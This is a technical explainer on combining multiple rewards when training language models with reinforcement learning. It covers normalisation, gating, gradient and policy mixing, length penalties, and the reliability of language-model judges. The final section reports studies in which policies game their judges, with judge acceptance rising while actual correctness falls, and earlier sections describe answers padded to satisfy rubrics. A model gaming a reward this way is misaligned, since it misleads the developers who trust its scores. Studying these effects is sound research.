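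Two other groups used GDPO as a baseline for their own methods and found little benefit over GRPO when reward models scored helpfulness and safety. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports average helpfulness of 5.17 for GDPO and 5.11 for GRPO, and average safety of 6.44 for GDPO and 6.41 for GRPO. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GDPO averaged 3.20 and GRPO 3.26 on one of the three test sets, and they were practically equal on the other two. But GDPO did much better on tool calling in the same paper, with correct format in 93.8% of cases compared with 64.4% for GRPO.

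Normalising two scores separately changes little if they vary by similar amounts, which may explain the results on helpfulness and safety. The comparison by Liang and colleagues also uses a formula for GDPO that rescales the final advantages within each group instead of over the batch, so it loses the distinction between passing one check and passing two.

A particular drawback of separate normalisation with judges is that a tiny difference in their scores can outweigh a broken formatting instruction. Suppose the judge gives answer A 0.81 and the other three 0.80, while the format scores stay as they were in the table. Adding the scores before normalising gives A an advantage of −0.99 and the two correctly formatted answers +1.00 each. Normalising before adding gives A +0.73 and those two +0.42 each.

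This problem gets worse late in training, when the answers in a group have become similar. Dividing by a number that doesn't depend on any single group would avoid the problem. Fang and colleagues do this in their method for helpfulness and safety, where they subtract each reward's group average and then divide both rewards by one shared scale.

### When one score is much easier to raise

Giving a less important score a smaller weight has no effect under GRPO in groups where only that score varies. Suppose four answers to a hard question are all wrong and two of them are short enough to earn a length reward. If that reward is 1, the short answers get advantages of +1 and the long ones −1. If it is 0.25, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor.

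GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so normalising doesn't remove their effect. But a smaller weight on length may only slow the shift towards short answers. If the policy can meet a length limit with little loss in its other scores, shorter answers get a higher reward at any positive weight, and training continues until nearly all answers are short.

Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight for correctness at 1 and lowering the weight for length. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. That share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

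Gating solved the problem more directly. Liu and colleagues write it as:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}}=\begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}}\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In their experiment, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. A short wrong answer therefore earned nothing, and the policy could no longer collect the easy reward while neglecting the hard one. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

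| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with gating made the model more accurate than it was before training. More answers exceeded the length limit, which is the intended result of putting correctness first. Once the gate was in place, each reduction in the length weight also let more answers exceed the limit, as expected.

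### Which score should be the gate?

Liu and colleagues made the easy score depend on the hard one. The example with answers A to D does the reverse, counting the judge's score, which is harder to raise, only if the answer passes the easy format check. This protects the user's instruction, but an answer can still earn the format point with almost no content, like the one-word "config" that passed a program's check earlier.

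The opposite gate would award the format point only to answers with a judge score of at least 0.6. The four totals would be 0.9, 1.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the advantages would be +0.09, +1.59, −0.65 and −1.03. The advantage of answer C, a weak answer in the right format, drops from +0.87 to −0.65, while the well-written answer that ignored the instruction ends slightly above average. A developer who cares about both kinds of failure can require an answer to meet both thresholds before giving it any reward.

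Every gate discards information. If no answer in a group passes the format check, the judge's scores have no effect, so the policy learns nothing about quality from that prompt. If the gate's threshold is on a judge's score, a small error in that score can also change the reward a lot. In this example, raising the score from 0.59 to 0.61 would add more than one point to the reward.

Multiplying the scores is a smoother alternative. An answer with a zero on any score still gets no reward, but otherwise the reward rises gradually with each score. Liang and colleagues compared multiplying with adding, both with GRPO. For tool calling, multiplying raised the share of answers in the correct format from 64.4% to 88.2%. On science questions, it lowered the overall score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 63.2 to 54.3. One likely reason is that the product of two pass-or-fail scores is zero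 unless both pass, so a weak model may rarely get any reward.

### Combining gradients

The scores can also stay separate until the algorithm updates the model. Fang and colleagues compute one gradient per reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest. They then merge the gradients with a method they call Objective-wise Reconciled Policy Gradient (ORPG).

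Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the two gradients. If they point in broadly similar directions, following either one also helps the other reward. Their sum is then a sensible update, except that the longer gradient dominates it. ORPG makes their contributions more equal. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the directions of the gradients, $c$ as the cosine of the angle between them and $s=g_1+g_2$, it computes:

$$v=\sqrt{\lVert g_1\rVert}\,u_1+\sqrt{\lVert g_2\rVert}\,u_2,\qquad z=\Big(1-\frac{c}{4}\Big)s+\frac{c}{4}\,\lVert s\rVert\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\qquad g=\lVert s\rVert\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

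If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, their contributions have a ratio of 9 to 1 in $s$ and 3 to 1 in $v$. The update mixes $s$ and $v$, with at most a quarter of the weight on $v$. The last step rescales the result to the length of the original sum, so only the direction changes.

If the gradients point in conflicting directions, ORPG removes the part of one gradient that works against the other:

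$$\tilde g_2=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1$$

With $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,1)$, the corrected $g_2$ is $(0,1)$. The second reward can still influence the update, but its gradient no longer opposes the first. ORPG corrects both gradients if the rewards matter equally, or only the lower-priority one if they don't.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, with correctness as the priority and a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The figures are averages over five tests:

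| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.3% | 1,392 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG did best on accuracy, but simply adding the separate gradients did nearly as well. Much of the advantage over GRPO and GDPO therefore probably comes from gating the length reward on correctness. Both versions with separate gradients compared lengths only among correct answers, whereas GRPO and GDPO rewarded any short answer.

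The gradient rules made more difference for helpfulness and safety. Adding the gradients gave scores of 5.19 and 6.70, compared with 5.59 and 6.90 for ORPG. Most of ORPG's gain came from balancing gradients that already agreed. When Fang and colleagues added the gradients without balancing them, they recorded no conflicts throughout the run, so helpfulness and safety were less opposed in this experiment than people usually assume.

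The same reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, and there was no KL penalty. The higher scores show that ORPG raises its two rewards more effectively, but people may or may not prefer the answers. Fang and colleagues tested the method with only two rewards. With more, it needs another rule for cases in which some gradients agree and others conflict.

GD²PO, another method from 2026, works at an earlier stage. It filters out advantages that conflict between rewards and changes how much each group of answers counts. In Fang and colleagues' tests, it performed about as well as GDPO.

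### Combining policies

Liang and colleagues go further and train a separate policy for each reward. The idea follows from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. If the total reward is a weighted sum whose weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, that policy is a product:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_k\Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_k(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big]^{\alpha_k}$$

Each bracket is, up to a constant, the ideal policy for one reward alone, so developers can in principle train these policies separately and choose the weights afterwards.

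Their method, PRISM, combines the policies as they write. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every possible token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. PRISM adds up the logits $z_k$ from the different policies and subtracts those of a "negative" policy, $z^-$, which training steers towards answers that fail on any of the rewards:

$$z=\sum_k \alpha_k z_k-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

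Leaving out the negative policy, suppose a quality policy gives a bullet point a logit of 2 and the word "The" a logit of 1, while a plain-prose policy gives them −1 and 2. With equal weights, the combined logits are 0.5 and 1.5, so "The" is more likely. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for plain prose, they are 1.4 and 1.2, so the bullet point is more likely. Changing the weights could therefore let the same trained model write lists for users who like them and prose for those who don't.

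All the policies share one language model, and each has its own short learned prefix. Training for the individual rewards changes both the model and the prefixes, but training for the negative policy changes only its prefix, which keeps bad behaviour out of the shared parameters.

PRISM had the best overall score on science questions for all three models that Liang and colleagues tested, but the margin varied greatly. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, it scored 62.7 and the next-best method scored 45.0, mostly because PRISM's answers followed the required format far more often. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 69.3 and 68.7. On each of the helpfulness and safety test sets, PRISM's average was higher than the best alternative's, by 0.04 to 0.15 points.

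Liang and colleagues also changed the reward weights after training for tool calling. They used three rewards, for correctness, format and longer reasoning, and tested three settings, each giving one reward a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each measure was highest in the setting that gave its reward the most weight.

The main drawback is that, with three rewards, PRISM has to run four versions of the model for every token it generates, both in training and in use. The versions can run in parallel, so users need not wait longer, but computation and memory grow with the number of versions. A product with millions of users would need a lot of extra hardware just to make the weights adjustable.

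Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that an earlier way of combining logits clearly reduced fluency, because it made the output incoherent. PRISM may be less vulnerable to this, since its answers during training come from the combined policy. When Liang and colleagues generated the training answers from the individual policies instead, the score on one tool-calling measure fell only from 53.5 to 52.5. They didn't measure the fluency of longer conversations.

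### Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach?

Some compromises are out of reach for a fixed weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a policy can write three kinds of answer to a question, scored for completeness and brevity. The numbers are invented:

| Answer | Completeness | Brevity | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
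| Full explanation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Short paragraph | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| One line | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |

The short paragraph never has the highest weighted sum, even though it is a reasonable compromise and neither of the other answers beats it on both scores. As the weight moves from completeness to brevity, the top-scoring answer changes directly from the full explanation to the single line. If the short paragraph scored 0.6 on both, it would have the highest sum whenever the weight on completeness was between 0.4 and 0.6.

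When answers are plotted with one score on each axis, a weighted sum can favour a compromise over the two extremes only if the compromise lies above the straight line joining them.

The KL penalty makes the jump less abrupt but doesn't remove the problem. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that writes all three kinds of answer equally often, the short paragraph falls from a third of answers to at most 16%, whatever the weights.

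This limit applies to individual answers. A policy that writes the full explanation half the time and the single line the other half averages 0.5 on both scores, better than the short paragraph's 0.4, so the weighted sum loses nothing on average. But each answer is still one extreme or the other, even for a user who wanted a moderately complete, moderately short one. Developers who look only at average scores would miss this.

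Multiplying the scores does favour the short paragraph, as the last column shows. So does a gate that requires at least 0.3 on both scores. These rules work because how much one score adds to the reward depends on the other, whereas in a sum a very high score can always make up for a zero.

Even when a compromise is achievable, finding the weights that produce it takes trial and error. Kong and colleagues note that performance doesn't change in proportion to the weights, and that a new preference requires retraining the policy from scratch.

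### Constraints and changing weights

Developers may find it easier to state a target than a weight. They can ask for the highest possible quality on the condition that at least 95% of answers pass the format check. The usual method keeps a weighted sum but adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training:

$$r=r_{\text{quality}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{format}},\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(0.95-\bar r_{\text{format}})\big)$$

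Here $\bar r_{\text{format}}$ is the current pass rate and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes. With $\eta=0.5$, a pass rate of 80% raises the weight by 0.075 at each step. Once 99% of answers pass, the weight falls by 0.02 at each step, so quality counts for more again.

This finds the weight automatically, but the policy takes time to respond to each change, so the weight can overshoot and swing back and forth. Liang and colleagues say constrained methods are often unstable in practice, although they did not test one. With GRPO, changing $\lambda$ has no effect in groups where only the format varies, for the same reason that a smaller length weight had none.

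A constraint of this kind applies only to the average, so a policy could reach 95% by always passing on most requests and always failing on one rare kind, such as requests for tables. A gate seems the better choice for explicit user instructions because it applies to each answer. A constraint suits general preferences, such as using headings in no more than a fifth of replies.

Weights can also change without a fixed target. Some methods choose which reward to emphasise next using a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and increasingly chooses those that have worked well. Kong and colleagues conclude that such methods require more computation without guaranteeing better results, and that they still work poorly when users' preferences differ. Their paper is a short position paper in favour of another approach, so it is weak evidence against changing the weights.

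A rule that shifts weight to whichever score is improving fastest calls for extra caution when one score comes from a judge, because the policy may be raising that score by exploiting the judge.

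## How can answers be kept short without losing quality?

Training against a judge or reward model tends to make chat answers longer, which is a problem when quality doesn't rise to match. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using a Skywork reward model. After 400 steps, the model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat requests, had grown from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

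A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before the answer that the user sees, and either can grow longer. Long reasoning uses computing time and makes the user wait. A long answer does both and also takes time to read. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, so users would have seen all 2,343 tokens.

### Why answers grow

One cause of longer answers is a judge that favours length even when the content is no better, as many older and smaller judges do. But a judge without this bias can still make answers longer if it scores them against a rubric. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reports that research plans became much longer in early training experiments, and points out that a longer text is likely to address more of the criteria. Suppose each paragraph has an independent 20% chance of meeting any given criterion.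 Three paragraphs then meet it 49% of the time, and six paragraphs 74% of the time. If all the criteria have positive weights, this doubling in length raises the expected reward by half, whether or not the reader needed the extra paragraphs.

The training algorithm can also contribute. In the version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, the loss averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. The push on each token of answer $i$, which has $\ell_i$ tokens, is therefore proportional to

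$$\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}$$

When the loss is averaged over each answer's tokens, an advantage of −1 gives each token of a 100-token answer a push of −0.01 and each token of a 400-token answer a push of −0.0025. The update therefore discourages long bad answers less per token than short ones. Among good answers, short ones get the stronger encouragement per token. On math problems, a group has no negative advantages once every answer is correct. A judge's graded scores nearly always leave some answers below average, so in chat the weaker penalty on long bad answers can last throughout training. The Dr. GRPO variant also removes this averaging.

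Hidden reasoning can grow even if the judge never sees it. When NVIDIA trained its open model Nemotron 3 Nano for chat, response length rose quickly, and most of the increase was in the reasoning, although the judge scored only the final answer (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). NVIDIA does not regard this as reward hacking, because the model was using more computation to get better scores. But chat requests rarely need so much reasoning.

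### Fixed limits and penalties on correct answers

Most remedies are additive, which means that they add a length term to the quality reward: $r+\lambda S$. DAPO, an open reinforcement learning system from 2025, uses a fixed limit with a linear ramp below it. With $\ell_T$ as the limit and $\ell_C$ as the width of the ramp, the term is:

$$S=\begin{cases}0 & \ell\le \ell_T-\ell_C\\[1ex] \dfrac{\ell_T-\ell_C-\ell}{\ell_C} & \ell_T-\ell_C<\ell\le \ell_T\\[1.5ex] -1 & \ell>\ell_T\end{cases}$$

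With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a ramp of 200 and $\lambda = 1$, an answer of 800 tokens loses nothing, one of 900 loses half a point, and any answer over 1,000 loses a full point. *Vero* uses a length penalty with the same shape.

This keeps answers from running into the maximum length, but it doesn't shorten a 700-token answer that should have had 70. A lower limit would penalize that padding, but it would also penalize good answers that need more space. Li and colleagues measured how much lower limits hurt performance in mathematics, using a hard cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 on AIME 2024 after plain GRPO, 34.8 with a cut-off at 8,000 tokens and 32.5 with one at 4,000. On the easier problems of MATH500, the three scores were about a point apart.

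Other methods use a gate and penalize length only when the answer is correct. One rule from 2025, by Arora and Zanette, is:

$$S=-\mathbb{1}[r=1]\;\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ell-\bar\ell}{\operatorname{std}(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. Dividing by the standard deviation is the weakness. On easy problems the policy writes answers of similar length, so the standard deviation is small and a few extra tokens are penalized heavily. In Li and colleagues' test, even the milder of two settings lowered the MATH500 score from 87.2 to 76.0, while the AIME score stayed at 41.4.

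Chat has no clear equivalent of a correct answer, so Li and colleagues tried counting any answer above a certain reward as a success. At every threshold they tested, the policy ended with a lower reward than under plain GRPO, and its answers became shorter than the starting model's.

### Comparing lengths within a group

An alternative to a fixed limit is to compare each answer with the others to the same prompt, so that the standard adjusts to the request. NVIDIA used this approach for Nemotron 3 Nano. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. A judge compares each answer with two others and gives it scores from 1 to 5, and the average of those scores is the base reward. The training code then computes how short each answer is relative to the group:

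$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

The shortest answer gets 1 and the longest gets 0. The code does this separately for the reasoning and the visible answer, subtracts the group's average from each, and adds both to the reward:

$$r_i=r_i^{\text{base}}+0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{think}}-\bar w^{\text{think}}\big)+0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{answer}}-\bar w^{\text{answer}}\big)$$

Subtracting the average makes the adjustments add up to zero. This doesn't change the advantages, but it keeps the average reward from changing with length, so developers can still use that average to see whether quality is improving. One drawback is that the formula considers only where an answer's length falls within its group's range. In a group whose answers run from 300 to 303 tokens, the longest loses as much relative to the shortest as in a group that runs from 300 to 900.

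The scheme also adds a bonus of 0.5 to the answer with the shortest reasoning in its group, but only if that answer's base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The same rule applies to the shortest visible answer. If length and quality were unrelated, the shortest of 16 answers would qualify in about a quarter of groups. NVIDIA reports that the scheme reduced verbosity by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, but gives no separate results for the penalty and the bonus.

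NVIDIA used these penalties again when training a small model for voice assistants and game characters (*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB*, November 2026). The model's reasoning and visible answers had both grown considerably longer during training. NVIDIA controlled this growth by increasing the penalties and switching off a filter that excluded answers from the update if they were cut off at the maximum length. Tightening and loosening both measures in cycles then improved accuracy while keeping length down. NVIDIA gives no figures for the cycles and doesn't explain why they helped. The loose phases may let the policy find better, longer answers, which the tight phases then shorten.

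The finished model scored somewhat higher than its starting point, Gemma-4-E4B-it, on a test of brevity. The test compares the length of each answer, excluding reasoning tokens, with that of a human-written reference, and a judge rates quality separately. The average of the two scores rose from 80.0 to 82.5 with reasoning on, and from 75.4 to 78.7 with it off. Some of that gain may come from better answers rather than shorter ones.

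### Multiplying instead of adding

Li and colleagues argue that adding a length term is the wrong approach, because a policy can collect the reward for brevity without answering well. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), multiplies the quality reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat r_i=r_i\cdot S_i,\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

The table compares this with subtracting $\lambda\,\ell_i/\bar\ell$ from the reward, for four invented answers with an average length of 300 words:

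| Answer | Quality | Words | GR3, α = 0.33 | Subtracting, λ = 0.2 | Subtracting, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 600 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | 260 | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| D | 0.2 | 40 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Under GR3, answer B moves ahead of A because it is nearly as good and half as long. Answer D stays last because GR3 multiplies the quality score, and D's score is low. Subtracting a heavy length penalty instead puts D first.

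The general argument compares how far each answer's reward lies from the group's average. For an additive term, the difference is

$$(r-\bar r)+\lambda\,(S-\bar S)$$

and for GR3 it is

$$\bar S\,(r-\bar r)+r\,(S-\bar S)-\operatorname{cov}(r,S)$$

In the additive version, the length term $(S-\bar S)$ always has weight $\lambda$. In GR3, its weight is the answer's own reward $r$, so being short raises the combined reward more for a good answer than for a bad one.

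Li and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by running a short trial. They take the largest value at which an answer with the group's highest quality and average length does not get a negative advantage in at least 99.9% of groups. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat. At the chat value, an answer of twice the average length gets only about 0.13% less reward than one of average length.

Such a small penalty can still matter because the chat reward passes the reward model's score, minus the score of a reference answer, through a sigmoid function, which flattens out as it approaches 1. Two answers that beat the reference by 6.0 and 6.5 points get 0.9975 and 0.9985, a difference of only 0.001. Late in training, the answers in many groups probably differ this little, which would make the length penalty as large as the differences in the reward for quality. This would fit the chat runs, where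 answers first grew longer and then became shorter once the reward had stopped rising.

The chat results are strong:

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
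| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

The AlpacaEval scores include the statistical correction for length, while the Arena-Hard-Auto scores do not. With plain GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but lost 6 on AlpacaEval, so the judge had probably scored its longer answers too highly. GR3 did at least as well as GRPO even on Arena-Hard-Auto, where longer answers might have had an advantage. However, both tests use language-model judges, and no people compared the answers.

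### Do additive penalties fail at every weight?

Li and colleagues tested several values of $\lambda$ and concluded that an additive penalty leads to rapid shortening and a severe loss of performance "for any choice of λ". This cannot be true in general, because a small enough penalty barely changes the reward. In the table of invented answers, an additive penalty with $\lambda=0.2$ ranks all four in the same order as GR3 and gives almost the same rewards. GR3 would also rank the nearly useless answer D first if $\alpha$ were above about 6.4.

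The argument is strongest when all the answers in a group are equally good. Only their lengths then affect the reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty weight $\lambda$, and a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one. GR3 avoids this problem when every answer is wrong, because the rewards are zero and stay zero when multiplied by the length factor. But if a judge gives every answer 0.3, GR3 also rewards only brevity, as strongly as if every answer had scored 0.9.

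Even a small additive length penalty can make answers too short and hurt performance. In a mathematics experiment in *Order-Grad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.2 for length. Under GRPO, performance was poor and the output collapsed into very short answers. They then rewarded correctness in the best two of every four answers and penalized length only in the longest two, with twice the weight. Accuracy stayed close to that of training without a penalty, and extremely long answers disappeared. Because they also changed how correctness was rewarded, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it does show that an additive penalty can work when it applies only to the longer answers.

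Weng, Bi and colleagues (September 2026) ran the best test of the claim for chat in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 13,000 open-ended prompts and compared GR3 with NVIDIA's additive method at several strengths. Training without length control improved quality, and the table shows how much of that gain each method kept. The last column shows their own method, QGLAS.

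| Reduction in length | GR3 | NVIDIA's method | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17% | 94.1% | 94.4% | 111.3% |
| 32–33% | 75.5% | 74.9% | 102.0% |
| 46–49% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 74.1% |

Multiplying by the penalty gave nearly the same results as adding it. NVIDIA's method also includes the bonus for good short answers, and Weng and colleagues avoided the problem with tied groups by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Under those conditions, the strength of the penalty mattered much more than whether it was added or multiplied.

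GR3 also did worse here than in Li and colleagues' own chat experiment, where it did not reduce quality. Li and colleagues kept answers near the length they had before training, whereas the middle row of this table is for answers about 25% shorter than the starting model's. Weng and colleagues also used much larger values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.6. All of these values met Li and colleagues' condition in at least 99.9% of groups, but the largest removed more than half of the quality gain, so the condition is not a reliable way to choose $\alpha$.

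### Letting quality decide the direction

Weng and colleagues trace much of the lost quality to answers whose advantage changes sign when length affects the reward. Suppose a group has a 400-word answer that scores 0.82 and a 200-word answer that scores 0.80. Training on quality alone reinforces the longer answer. With GR3 and $\alpha=0.3$, the rewards become 0.59 and 0.67, so training discourages the longer answer instead.

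They counted such reversals by applying GR3 with this $\alpha$ to stored answers. The sign changed for 5.1% of answers with reward-model scores, 11.5% with a judge's overall ratings and 18.6% with a judge's rubric scores. When they converted the same scores to pass or fail, at most 0.7% changed. Graded scores are more vulnerable because the gaps between answers are often small.

Some reversals may be justified. A gap of 0.02 may be noise in the judge's score, and many users would prefer the answer with half the words. To test this, Weng and colleagues retrained with GR3 and changed only the reversed advantages. When they set those advantages to zero, the policy kept 86.8% of the quality gain instead of 75.5%, with almost the same reduction in length. When they restored the original advantages, it kept 80.0%. Separate runs of unmodified GR3 ranged from about 72% to 80%, so the smaller improvement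 could be chance, but the larger one suggests that reversals do some harm.

QGLAS prevents reversals by computing the advantages from quality alone and adding a length bonus afterwards:

$$\tilde A_i=A_i+\lambda_g h_i$$

The bonus $h_i$ is zero unless the answer already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average positive-advantage answer. It grows as the answer gets shorter relative to that average and reaches its maximum of 1 at half the average length. The strength $\lambda_g$ is larger in groups where the good answers have similar quality scores and smaller in groups where one is clearly better.

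For the four invented answers, A to D, the advantages before the bonus are +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4 (without dividing by the standard deviation). Only A and B are above average, and their average length is 450 words. With the settings from the main experiment, B gets a bonus of 0.17, which raises its advantage to +0.37, above A's +0.3. The bonus doesn't reward C and D for being short or penalize A for being long.

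QGLAS shortened answers by about 32% while keeping the whole quality gain for Qwen3-4B and 98.4% of it for the larger GLM-4.7-Flash. When a judge supplied the reward, either with a rubric or as an overall rating, QGLAS kept 99.4% of the gain and shortened answers by 28 to 29%. Adapting the strength to each group was important. With a fixed strength, the policy kept only 82.0% of the gain, even though no advantage changed sign.

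These results are less useful for chat than they look. The lengths include hidden reasoning, so the visible answers may have shortened by much more or much less than a third. The quality figure is an average over three tests, which hides a decline in following instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash's IFBench score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after training on the reward model's scores alone. With QGLAS it fell to 39.0, so length control caused little of the decline but did not reverse it.

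### Limits on the visible answer

Goel and colleagues limited only the part that people read. Their model could reason for as long as it liked, but it had to put the finished research plan between two tags and keep it to 750 words. The reward was:

$$r=\frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}}-\mathbb{1}[\text{plan over 750 words or tags missing}]$$

A plan that meets eight of ten criteria earns 0.8 if it has 750 words and −0.2 if it has 751. This steep penalty is workable because the starting model already stayed within the limit more than 99% of the time, so the rule only had to keep plans from getting longer.

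The plans became more complicated despite the limit. Machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training, and gave the trained model's plan the higher overall score 70% of the time. But they preferred it only 44% of the time on how clear it was to carry out, and 36% on whether it was feasible without unnecessary steps. Goel and colleagues suspect that the judge was poor at assessing cost and effort. The rubric probably contributed too by rewarding plans for covering more points, since a model that can't add words can still fit more steps into the same space.

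A judge can also score length if it is given the count. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics problems by asking a judge whether the answer was correct and whether the solution had between 200 and 500 characters. A program counted the characters, and the judge's prompt included the result. The reward was the sum of the logarithms of the judge's two probabilities of "yes". Like multiplying the scores, this makes a very low score on one question hard to offset. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 give a reward of −4.7, while 0.5 and 0.5 give −1.4.

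By the end of training, solutions were nearly half as long as those from a run without the length question, and accuracy was not significantly lower. The model had replaced much of its prose with dense mathematical expressions. That is fine for reaching the right number, but a pupil who wanted an explanation might need more prose.

A program could check a fixed range like this one without a judge. Giving the judge the word count would be more useful for questions a program can't answer, such as whether 480 words is too long for a particular request. Rentschler and Roberts did not test that kind of question.

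## Does a higher judge score mean a better answer after training?

The chat experiments on length used language models to judge whether quality had held up. The score from the judge that supplies the reward can't show this because it is bound to rise during training, as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues could separate bias from quality because they had planted the bias themselves. Researchers using an ordinary judge need some other standard to tell the two apart.

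School mathematics supplies one, since every problem has a correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on such problems with GRPO. The judge saw the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how probable it found "yes" when asked whether the solution was right. These are some of the results on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps:

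| Policy | Judge | Solved before | Solved after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |

The judges accepted more answers after training, but no policy solved clearly more problems. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that was correct until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

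Wang then trained the policies again with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had kept it from improving. The smaller policy had no detectable gain, so the judge explains why it got worse in the earlier training but not why it failed to improve.

A request for advice has no answer key. Two larger studies from 2026 use stronger language models as a substitute.

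### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. As a reference, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's comes from different verdicts on the same criteria.

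Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on answers to 1,000 questions in each field:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
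| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The "wrongly accepted" figures are shares of all verdicts, although the paper calls them false-positive rates. They would be higher as shares of unmet criteria only. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were false acceptances, the kind a policy can exploit. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one, and trained one policy with each judge in each field.

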